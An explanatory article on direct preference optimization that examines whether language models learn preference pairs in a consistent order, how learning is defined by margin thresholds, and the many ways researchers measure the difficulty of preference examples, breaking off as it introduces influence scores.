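# What the order in which models learn preference examples reveals about the values they acquire

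## What is preference training, and when has an example been learned?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect many prompts with two answers each, mark the better answer, and train the model to raise that answer's probability relative to the other's. The model learns to distinguish the two answers in some pairs early in training and in others only near the end. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that this order stays much the same when the random seed and the training data change.

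If models always learn some preference pairs first and others last, does that order show which values a model holds firmly? If it does, developers could use a training log to tell which values are likely to give way later. But holding a value firmly can mean several measurable things, such as the value surviving further training, and "learned" and "value" both have technical meanings here.

### From raw text to preference pairs

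Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The result, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, after which it replies that the capital is Paris.

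Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model only examples of what to write. A preference pair also shows it what to avoid, because it contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Human raters chose the preferred answers in the early datasets. According to Lambert, a strong language model now chooses them in most of the popular open datasets.

The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a second network. This reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual formula for turning these numbers into predicted choices goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

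P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT model.

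*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, places a stage of reinforcement learning after preference training, using tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer. Recipes in 2026 vary a good deal, but preference pairs remain in use. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model that goes straight from SFT to training on these pairs.

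### The DPO loss

That model's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind most of the research on learning order. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF problem has a known best solution. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

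where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, π₀ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the model from before preference training), and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model itself:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can realistically compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between rewards. So Z(x) cancels. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is

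margin = β(log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)) − β(log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x))

loss = −log σ(margin)

The first bracket is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer. The second is the same quantity for the rejected answer. Their difference, times β, is the implicit reward margin, called "implicit" because no separate reward model produces it. The loss is large when the margin is negative and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

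The reference model is the baseline for both brackets. β sets how much a given movement from that baseline changes the reward. For a margin of 0.5, the two brackets must differ by 5 if β is 0.1 and by 50 if β is 0.01. A large β therefore keeps the model near its starting point, as Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert both explain. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report the opposite from their own DPO runs, with less movement at small β. The two accounts may be compatible, because β also multiplies the gradient (the direction and size of each update). In a run of fixed length, a model trained with a small β could move slowly towards a more distant end point.

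The gradient also weights each pair by σ(−margin), so pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order count for more. At the first update this weight is exactly one half for every pair, so any early difference in how fast the model learns pairs must come from how the network represents the two answers or from how much updates on one pair carry over to others.

### A worked example

A model assigns a probability to each token in an answer, and the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.3, has a log-probability of roughly −120.

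Suppose β = 0.01, the value that Gao and colleagues used. During training, the log-probability of the chosen answer rises from −120 to −110, and that of the rejected answer falls from −100 to −140. The margin is then 0.01 × (10 + 40) = 0.5, and the loss falls from −log σ(0) = 0.693 to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the implicit reward now corresponds to a 62% chance that a rater picks the chosen answer, up from 50%.

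The starting value is 0.693 for every pair, because the trained model and the reference model are the same network before the first update. Both brackets are therefore zero, and so is the margin, even for pairs on which the SFT model already heavily favoured the chosen answer. Gao and colleagues count a pair as learned from the step after which its margin stays above a fixed threshold, so "learned" means that training has changed the model enough on that pair. The model may still favour the rejected answer on a learned pair, or it may have favoured the chosen answer before preference training.

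Four invented pairs, all with β = 0.01, show how far these things can come apart.

| Pair | Log-probability of chosen answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Margin at the end | More probable answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −120 → −110 | −100 → −140 | 0.5 | chosen |
| B | −170 → −160 | −100 → −140 | 0.5 | rejected |
| C | −120 → −130 | −100 → −160 | 0.5 | chosen |
| D | −100 → −100 | −140 → −140 | 0 | chosen |

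Pair A is the worked example. Pair B has the same margin and the same loss, but the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability because the chosen answer started so far behind. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the loss at which a pair flips depends on the gap between its two answers in the reference model. By their formula, pair A flips once its loss drops to 0.598, while pair B flips only at 0.403. Pairs like B are common. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss, after which the model began to overfit. Some of these "wrong" orders are probably artefacts of length, since every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability and chosen answers tend to be longer.

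In pair C, both answers have become less probable, and the margin has grown only because the rejected one fell further. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) treats this as a general tendency of DPO. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair, and the margin does not show which ones.

Pair D complicates any argument that infers a model's values from the order in which it learns examples. The model has favoured the chosen answer by a wide margin since before preference training began, but the pair counts as unlearned until training widens that margin. A pair's late place in the order therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the preference.

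Not every margin should keep growing. Chen and colleagues also calculated that, if the data recorded the true share of raters who preferred each response, perfect training would end with a margin equal to the log-odds of that share. If raters split 60 to 40, the ideal margin is about 0.41, and a model that stops there has matched the raters as well as it can.

### What a pair can teach

A preference pair records which answer won but not the reason. The reason may be a value, a style or a skill.

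Bhatia and colleagues define a model's values by its answers to questions that call for a normative judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and not by its answers to factual questions such as "What is the current immigration rate?" They classify the stance of each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and take the model's value on a topic to be its average stance over many questions. A value in this sense is a position that the model expresses consistently, so a single answer is not enough to establish one. The definition does not cover conviction or inner experience.

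In an invented pair that teaches a value, a user asks whether to talk their father out of ending his cancer treatment. The chosen answer treats the decision as the father's and suggests listening to his reasons, while the rejected answer, equally long and gentle, advises the family to press him to continue. In a pair that teaches a style, a user might ask how to descale a kettle. Both answers describe the same method with vinegar, but the chosen one uses two plain sentences, while the rejected one opens with an apology and has three headings. In a pair that teaches a skill, a user might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. The chosen answer is 16:25, and the rejected one is 16:45 because of an addition error.

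Real pairs are harder to classify. Lambert illustrates style with a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, but one could fairly call the difference kindness, which sounds like a value. The clearest value-type pairs in this literature are probably those in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024). Im and Li took statements that fit or contradict a persona, such as "agreeableness" or "subscribes to total utilitarianism", asked the model whether it would say each one, and trained it to answer Yes or No accordingly. The model learned some personas faster than others. Even here, a Yes to a one-line statement is weak evidence of how the model would handle a real dilemma.

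Other developers build pairs without values in mind. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, note that earlier work presented preference training mainly as a way to align models with human values, and they aimed to use it to improve reasoning instead. For their reasoning models, they took each chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and each rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, so that the two would differ in competence. For their chat models, they also adjusted answer lengths to encourage a concise style.

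The general-purpose datasets contain little about values either. Bhatia and colleagues examined two of the most widely used, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, focusing on the pairs closest in topic to their own value-laden questions, where a difference in values should be easiest to find. In most of these pairs, the two answers took nearly the same stance and differed in verbosity, tone or writing style. Gao and colleagues measured their consistent learning order on a version of UltraFeedback, so that order is probably mostly one of styles and skills. It reflects values only through the minority of pairs that differ in them.

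Two responses that differ in values usually differ in other ways too, and the DPO loss has no term that separates these differences. If the kinder answers in a dataset are also longer, the margin on those pairs can grow because the model has learned to write longer answers.

Learning order is also different from the order in which developers feed data to the model. A pair in the fifth batch may not cross the threshold until step 600, while a pair that never appears in training may cross it at step 50 because updates on similar pairs carry over. Gao and colleagues measured only held-out pairs, on which the model never trains, so a pair's position in the training data cannot explain when the model learned it. Developers can sort their data from easy to hard, which is called curriculum learning, but they have to measure learning order.

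## Do models learn preference examples in the same order every time?

In the one large experiment on this question, models learned preference examples in nearly the same order every time. Gao and colleagues trained four language models with DPO, ten times each, and recorded the step at which each run learned each of 300 preference pairs. Pairs learned early in one run tended to be learned early in the others. The evidence for a consistent order is good for repeated runs of one model, weaker for comparisons between models, and only indirect for other training methods.

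### The learned step

The measure comes from research on image classifiers. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, recorded the epoch (one pass through the training data) from which a network labelled an image correctly and went on doing so until training ended. Preference training has no labels of that kind, so Gao and colleagues put a threshold δ on the implicit reward margin instead:

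learned step = min { t₀ : margin(t) > δ for every t > t₀ }

Here margin(t) is a pair's margin after t updates, and δ is 0.4. If a pair's margin rises above 0.4 at step 120, falls back below it at step 180 and stays above it from step 211 onwards, its learned step is 210. An early rise that doesn't last therefore doesn't count as learning, but a single dip near the end of a run can move a pair from the start of the order to the end. A pair whose margin never exceeds 0.4 gets the last step of the run, because no later step could violate the condition, so the end of the order mixes pairs the model learned slowly with pairs it didn't learn at all.

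The threshold also causes a problem for questions on which people disagree. When raters split 60 to 40, the ideal margin is 0.41, just above the threshold. When they split 55 to 45, the ideal margin is 0.20, so a model that matched its raters exactly on a moral question would never count as having learned the pair. Most datasets record one verdict per pair, but similar pairs with opposite verdicts can have the same effect. Some value-type pairs may therefore come late in the order because raters disagreed about them, not because they were hard to learn.

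Gao and colleagues used held-out pairs to keep the shuffling of the training data from affecting the order in which pairs were learned. The order of training data can affect what a model learns first. When Wu and colleagues showed networks the hardest images first, the networks learned harder images sooner. But because the pairs are held out, the learned step measures how soon training on other pairs generalizes to a given pair. A model trained directly on that pair might learn it much faster, or at a different place in the order.

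### Forty runs

The 300 test pairs came from UltraFeedback-binarized, a version of the UltraFeedback dataset with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. The four models belonged to the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, Gao and colleagues drew ten subsets of the training data and ran DPO on each, with varying random seeds, for a total of 40 runs. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948.

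Ranking examples this way takes a lot of computation, because it requires evaluating every test pair after every update. If all the runs lasted 948 steps, the experiment required calculating more than 11 million margins. That is why it used only 300 pairs, and why the same researchers substituted validation loss, which takes less computation, in the rest of their work.

They plotted the results with a row for each pair and a column for each run, and sorted the rows by average learned step. A plot sorted in this way would show a faint gradient even if every run had its own random order, so the better evidence is in the comparisons between runs. For these they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the steps themselves and compares only the rankings. That is sensible, because models learn at different speeds. Without ties, the formula is

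ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two runs. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1. If one run learns five pairs in the order A, B, C, D, E and another learns them in the order B, A, C, E, D, then four pairs have moved by one place and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Gao and colleagues describe the order as "remarkably consistent across runs", but they show the correlations between runs only as shades of colour, without values. They do print correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 for the four models, but these are between average learned step and average validation loss. Averaging removes noise, so these figures don't show how closely single runs agree. If two single runs correlated at only 0.4, the averages of two independent sets of ten such runs would still correlate at about 0.87.

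The other comparison tests whether runs agree on which pairs fall in the harder half. For any two runs, the researchers took the 150 pairs with the highest learned steps in each and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two runs that shared 135 of the 150 would score 135/165, or 0.82. The baseline is 0.33, because two random halves would share about 75 pairs. The overlap was high for each model, though the researchers again did not print the values. The test is coarse, because reshuffling the pairs within each half would not change the score.

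Agreement between models is harder to judge. The caption to these results claims a consistent order for "different runs of the same LLM", while the main text extends the claim to different models. Some further evidence comes from a comparison of Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which used another dataset and measured difficulty by validation loss. Most examples that were easy for a smaller model were also easy for a larger one, and most that were hard for a larger model were also hard for a smaller one. But the researchers counted 81% of the data as easy for the largest model, so about 81% of any random selection would also have counted as easy for it. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better when 7-billion-parameter models had ranked its training data than when 3-billion-parameter models had. Small and large models seem to share much, but not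 all, of the order.

### Other data, other algorithms

The 300 test pairs and the training subsets all came from the same dataset. Two runs with different training data therefore used different pairs of the same kinds, in roughly the same proportions. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on another dataset, such as one of medical dilemmas, would learn the 300 pairs in the same order. The seed and the data also changed together between runs, so the results don't show how much each matters.

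The experiments also covered a narrow range of training setups. Gao and colleagues trained for one epoch and, for their analyses, used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They describe the four models as differing in training stage, but the SFT models in their other experiments were all trained on the same chat dataset, UltraChat-200k. A model fine-tuned differently might start with different preferences and learn the pairs in a different order. The researchers limit their conclusions to DPO.

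Nobody seems to have published a repetition of the 40-run experiment with another algorithm, a separate reward model or much larger models. In the closest study of separate reward models, *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets of human choices. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. For each pair, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the human's choice, separately for models that had trained on the pair and models that had not. They then ran a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The scores of individual pairs correlated strongly between the two sizes, though less so for held-out pairs, where each score from the larger model was based on only two runs.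 Because these scores come from the end of training, they show that the same pairs were hard for both sizes, but not that the models learned them in the same order.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for collecting preference data, trained a reward model with five random seeds. The overall benchmark score varied by about 0.011, but the score on one category varied by 0.072, and the paper concludes that the ability to resolve subtle differences between answers depends heavily on the seed. Subtle pairs are probably learned late, since *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that DPO makes slower progress on pairs with close ratings. If learning order depends on the seed in the same way, it should therefore be less stable for late pairs than for early ones. That would make it harder to identify weakly learned values from a single training run, because doing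 so relies most on the positions of the late pairs.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on reasoning problems that combine several steps. When the training data mix easy and hard problems, the easier ones become learnable first, even if no one schedules them that way. Progress on each level makes the next one tractable if difficulty rises smoothly, but if there is a gap in difficulty, training stalls for a long time before it moves on. This result predicts an order from easy to hard only for problems with a correct answer, and it doesn't address whether two runs would learn individual preference pairs in the same order.

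### A shared order in other networks

Researchers found shared learning orders well before anyone looked for them in preference training. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 from different random starting points. For most images, either nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong, and as training went on, images shifted from nearly all wrong to nearly all right. If the copies had learned independently, about half of them would have classified a typical image correctly at the stage when each copy was right half the time.

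They then gave each image a score, its average accuracy over all copies and all epochs, which is high for images that the networks learn early. The scores correlated at 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies, and still at 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with nearly twice the error rate. The stronger network first learned the images that the weaker one could learn and then learned others. Hacohen and colleagues also trained networks on separate parts of a dataset, much as was later done with preference pairs, and found almost the same order on a common test set.

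*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) offers the closest parallel to preference pairs in this older work. It used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs to test small language models during pretraining. Each pair contained a grammatical sentence and an almost identical one with an error, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Models with different seeds did well and badly on the same sets from early in training, and the results of two models of different sizes correlated above 0.9 when the researchers compared them at equal levels of overall performance. The two sizes also largely agreed on individual sentence pairs. Changing the source of the training text, such as from books and Wikipedia to film subtitles or news, disturbed the order more than changing the seed did, although the effect shrank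 as training went on. The 40 DPO runs did not include this kind of change.

More recent work extends the pattern to larger models and a wider range of skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining and tested them on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For each model, they ordered the tasks by when it first passed a fixed level of accuracy. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. But the orders were no longer consistent when the threshold was a given fraction of the model's own best accuracy on each task.

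This matters for the learned step, which also uses a fixed threshold. Suppose the margins of two pairs grow at the same relative pace, but one ends at 2.0 and the other at 0.5. The first passes 0.4 after a fifth of its total growth, and the second only after four fifths. The first pair therefore counts as learned earlier because its margin ends up higher. The learned step closely matches validation loss, which depends only on the margin at the end of training, and this suggests that the effect is common. A stable learning order may therefore largely reflect a stable ranking of how much training changes each pair's margin, and have less to do with timing than its name suggests.

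### Where the shared order breaks down

Gao and colleagues take the stable order as evidence of "inherent example difficulties". But in the older experiments, the shared order disappeared under some conditions, which gives reason to doubt that the difficulties are inherent.

Some of these conditions concern the data. Hacohen and colleagues took a kind of network whose copies had learned photographs in a shared order and trained it to classify artificial striped patches. The copies learned the task, but they learned the patches in different orders. The shared order also vanished when the researchers shuffled the labels of real photographs, so that the networks could only memorize them. Evidently, neural networks do not inherently learn examples in a common order.

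The order also depends on the type of model, not just the data. On a standard set of photographs, Hacohen and colleagues compared neural networks with AdaBoost, an older method that adds up many simple classifiers, and found that the two orders correlated at only 0.35. Wu and colleagues compared 142 combinations of network design and training method, and found much closer agreement among convolutional networks (a design specialized for images) than between these and simpler, fully connected ones. Choshen and colleagues found that models that predict each word by counting short sequences of words did not follow the order that neural models shared.

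A stable order thus depends on both the kind of data and the kind of model. Hacohen and colleagues found that the same image could be easy in one dataset and hard in another, and the same could easily be true of preference pairs. A dataset might contain 20 pairs that favour respecting a patient's refusal of treatment and 5,000 that favour short answers. Every large random subset would keep roughly that ratio, so every run might learn the refusal pairs late, and the order would look extremely stable. If the developers added 5,000 more refusal pairs, the model might learn them early, and that order would be just as stable, even though the pairs would still express the same value.

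The inference from a stable order to a deep value is even weaker. If a pair came early in all 40 runs, that would show that this kind of training reliably moves the pair's margin past 0.4 in few steps. It would take separate experiments to test whether the model then acts on the same preference in an unfamiliar situation, or keeps it through later training on something else, and the 40 runs included neither test.

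## How is the difficulty of a preference example measured?

Researchers have measured the difficulty of preference pairs in about ten ways. Some measures follow a model through training, some evaluate a finished model once, and others use only the text or a separate judge's scores for the two answers. These measures often disagree about which pairs are hard, so any claim that a value is hard for a model to learn depends on the measure used.

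### Learned step and validation loss

The learned step is the most direct measure, but finding it for every pair in a dataset takes too much compute. Ranking the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback in a single run of 950 updates would mean calculating about 58 million margins.

Validation loss, the substitute that Gao and colleagues used, is the DPO loss of a pair under scoring models that did not train on it. They split the data at random into two halves, trained a scoring model on each half with DPO, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They did this three times with new splits. That made six scoring models, three of which could score any given pair:

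validation loss = average over the three scoring models of −log σ(margin)

Scoring 61,000 pairs in this way takes 183,000 margins, plus the equivalent of three full training runs to produce the scoring models.

The measure that takes less compute has a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step, which justifies using it instead. But both measures are functions of the same margin, so the correlation isn't independent evidence that the pairs are difficult.

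The two measures do differ in some ways. Validation loss doesn't reflect timing, so a pair whose margin reaches 0.6 at step 100 and stays there gets the same loss as one that only reaches 0.6 at the last step. Averaging the loss across the scoring models also makes it higher when their margins differ. Three margins of 0.5 give a validation loss of 0.474, while margins of 1.5, 0 and 0 have the same mean but give 0.529. Validation loss also has no natural cut-off, and its scale varies between models, so Gao and colleagues call a pair difficult if its loss is above a chosen percentile, meaning that it is harder than most of its dataset.

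### When a learned pair is still in the wrong order

A pair can count as learned while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability, as with pair B in the earlier table. Suppose that training with β = 0.01 raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −150 to −140 and lowers that of the rejected answer from −100 to −135. The margin is then 0.01 × (10 + 35) = 0.45. If it stays there, the pair counts as learned, even though the model gives the rejected answer about 150 times the probability of the chosen one.

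Chen and colleagues separate the two things that "learned" could mean here. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Their theorem on when a pair flips connects the two through the reference model's initial error:

c = log π₀(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)

This is positive when the reference model favours the rejected answer. Rearranging the DPO margin gives

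margin = β(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) + c)

The chosen answer has therefore caught up exactly when the margin is at least βc, or equivalently when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). In the example c is 50, so the margin must reach 0.5 and the loss must fall from its current 0.493 to 0.474. If β were 0.1, the same pair would need a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, which is close to a perfect fit.

DPO's gradient depends on the margin, and the loss does not change in any special way when the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. With β = 0.01, a pair that has just crossed the margin threshold of 0.4 is in the right order only if c was 40 or less.

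Finished models often rank the two answers in the wrong order too. Chen and colleagues tested a range of openly available preference-trained models on common preference datasets and found ranking accuracies below 60%. One of them, Zephyr-7B-DPO, ranked 42% of pairs correctly on a dataset with several raters per pair, or 54% when the researchers divided each log-probability by the answer's length. Perfect optimization of the DPO objective would have given 98% or 99% for a typical value of β.

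The initial error c can itself serve as a measure of difficulty, and it can be calculated from the reference model without any training. It shows how far training must move a pair to reverse the order of its answers, but not how soon the margin will grow. Since all margins start at zero, a pair with a very large c could still be among the first that a model learns. Gao and colleagues did not report c for their pairs, and the model may well still favour the rejected answer on some of the pairs it learned early.

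Ranking accuracy also has limits, because a model can rank one answer above another and still practically never write either, as when their log-probabilities are −135 and −140. Chen and colleagues also tracked win rate, which is how often a judge preferred a model's own answers to a baseline. Win rate rose with ranking accuracy early in DPO training, but later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A margin or ranking on two prewritten answers is therefore only indirect evidence of the position a model takes on a moral question. Direct evidence requires asking the model and reading what it writes.

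### Length and perplexity

Answer length is easy to measure, and it may also affect the learned step. With β = 0.01, a margin of 0.4 requires the log-probability changes of the two answers to differ by 40, and each change is a sum over tokens. If both answers have 20 tokens, training must shift each token's log-probability by an average of 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. If both have 400 tokens, the average shift need only be 0.05, or about 5% in probability. Long pairs could therefore cross the threshold through small per-token changes that would leave a short pair unlearned.

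The figure of 40 depends on β. Gao and colleagues report a β of 0.01 for their main experiments and list the same value in all their DPO settings, but they don't state β for the runs that measured learning order. They probably used 0.01 there too. If they used 0.1, a difference of 4 would have been enough.

If anything, the evidence suggests that difficult pairs have longer answers. Gao and colleagues found that pairs with a high validation loss tended to have slightly longer answers, though the easy and difficult groups overlapped heavily. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs by their measure were "substantially longer" than the easy ones. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) selected the 10% of a dataset with the lowest margins, and the answers in that subset were about 7% longer than average.

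Summing over tokens may also explain this. Longer pairs can reach larger positive or negative totals, so they should be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. A long pair could come early because many small gains add up, or late because many small losses do. Length would then predict difficulty poorly even if it strongly affects the measurement.

Dividing the margins by length may not solve this problem. When Qi and colleagues did this and selected a tenth of the data, the resulting reward model was slightly less accurate on a standard benchmark (0.742, compared with 0.759 without normalization). But that comparison measures how useful the selected pairs are for training, and a pair can be difficult without being useful.

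Perplexity does correct for length. For an answer of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−log π(y|x) / T)

An answer of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −120 has a perplexity of exp(1.2), or 3.3, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.3 equally likely tokens at each step. Computing perplexity takes only one pass through the model per answer. But perplexity describes how predictable a single text is to the model, and a preference pair depends on the difference between two texts. In the earlier example of the train that leaves at 14:50, the answers 16:25 and 16:45 may be almost equally predictable to a model that can't do the sum. Gao and colleagues note that it is controversial whether perplexity and length are reliable measures of difficulty. They left perplexity out of their comparison with validation loss, so it is unclear how well perplexity would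 predict learning order.

### Margins from a finished model

Qi and colleagues used a public model that had already gone through preference training, along with its SFT version, so they didn't have to train any scoring models. With these two models, they calculated each pair's implicit reward margin, which they call the implicit reward gap. The margin is specific to the public model, which may differ in design and training data from the model that the developers want to train. Scoring a pair takes four passes, one for each answer under each model. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, calculating the gaps and then training on the hardest tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on everything. The public model could have trained on some of the pairs it scores, in which case a large gap could reflect memorization.

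The researchers justify treating small gaps as difficult with two properties of the DPO loss. The gradient is stronger at a gap of zero than at a large positive one, and the model is most uncertain about which answer is better when the gap is zero. But these properties don't support their ranking, which starts from the most negative gap. As the gap falls further below zero, the gradient weight keeps growing, but the model becomes less uncertain. The top of the ranking therefore holds the pairs that the model gets most confidently wrong, and some of these surely have faulty labels.

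Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a common measure that ignores the sign of the margin and uses only its absolute value. If three pairs have final margins of −3, 0 and 3, the pair at −3 is the hardest by signed margin. By absolute margin, the pair at 0 is the hardest and the other two are equally easy. By learned step, the pairs at −3 and 0 tie for hardest.

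The learned step is seriously ambiguous for value-type pairs because it puts pairs with a margin near zero and pairs with a margin of −3 together at the end of the order. A margin near zero means that preference training barely moved the model on that pair, while a margin of −3 means that training moved it towards the position rejected in the data.

### Scores from an outside judge

Many datasets come with a rating for each answer, usually from a strong language model. The simplest measure of difficulty is the difference:

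score gap = s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)

A small gap means the judge rated the two answers similarly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses this measure because it takes no extra work when the dataset already includes ratings. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, and in a smaller dataset called Argilla, have a gap below 1.0. The paper found that DPO makes slower progress on close pairs by training copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different gaps. The margins also grew largest on the set with the widest gaps.

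Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps hardly predict learning order. They divided a dataset into easy, medium and difficult pairs by validation loss, then compared the groups on answer length, GPT-4's ratings and scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. For each measure, they looked at the chosen answer's value and the difference between the two answers. None of these six quantities separated the groups. Difficult pairs tended to have more negative reward gaps, but Gao and colleagues call the trend not statistically significant because the distributions overlapped so much. Heavy overlap does not establish that, since the groups' averages can still clearly differ, but it does show that a pair's rating gap is a poor predictor of whether the pair will be difficult.

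The two results are compatible, because a weak tendency in individual pairs can become a visible difference between groups of 5,000. One experiment also trained separate models on close and on clear pairs, while the other examined both kinds using models trained on a mixture. *Less is More* (2025) supports the finding for individual pairs. It reports a "notably weak" correlation between implicit and outside margins, and some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative outside margins.

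A likely reason is that different examples are hard for the judge and for the model in training. A judge that can add will rate 16:25 far above 16:45, which makes the pair easy for the judge, but a small model may never learn to tell the two answers apart. The kettle example may be hard for the judge, with almost equal ratings because both answers describe the same method, but the model could quickly learn to tell two plain sentences from three headings.

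Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of margin:

alignment potential = |outside margin| − |implicit margin|

The score is high when the reward model rates the two answers very differently and the language model does not yet. In one example, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the score would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the faulty pair would look extremely valuable. With the absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

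That works well when the judge has made a mistake. On a moral question, the same numbers could mean that the judge and the model favour different answers, and no calculation can settle which is right. The formula would rate such a pair as of little use for training, although it may be the kind of pair that reveals a difference in values. The ranking also depends on β, because the implicit margin contains β and the outside margin does not. As β approaches zero, the ranking approaches that of the outside margin alone. For very large β, it is the reverse of the ranking by implicit margin.

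### Data maps

Researchers mapped datasets by difficulty before DPO existed. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained text classifiers. After every epoch, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each training example's correct label. The average over the epochs is the model's confidence on that example, and the standard deviation is its variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability were easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability were hard to learn, and those with high variability were ambiguous. Making the map takes little extra compute, because training produces the probabilities anyway.

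For preference pairs, σ(margin) is the natural counterpart of the label probability. A map of this kind would separate pairs that move back and forth during training from pairs that never move. The learned step can place both kinds together at the end of the order.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, took their inspiration from this work but built something different. Their map contains no training dynamics. They score every answer to a prompt with a judge, with a reward model, or by its similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o, and then plot the average score (quality) against the variance (variability). With two answers, each score lies half the gap away from the average, so

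variability = (s₁ − s₂)² / 4

Ranking by variability is then the same as ranking by the size of the score gap. High variability marks an ambiguous example on the older map, but on the newer one it marks an obvious choice between a good answer and a bad one.

The newer map adds the average of the two scores. Scores of 9 and 8 give the same gap as scores of 3 and 2, but the model is choosing between two good answers in the first case and two bad ones in the second. Lee and colleagues put the cost of a reference score at about half a cent per sample, compared with 67 cents for a human preference label. However, the map relies on outside scores, which are only weakly related to validation loss, and this probably limits what it can show about learning order.

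### Influence

The most elaborate measure asks what training on a pair does to the rest of the model's preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculated the influence of a pair d as the product of two gradients:

influence(d) = ∇L(validation set) · ∇loss(d)

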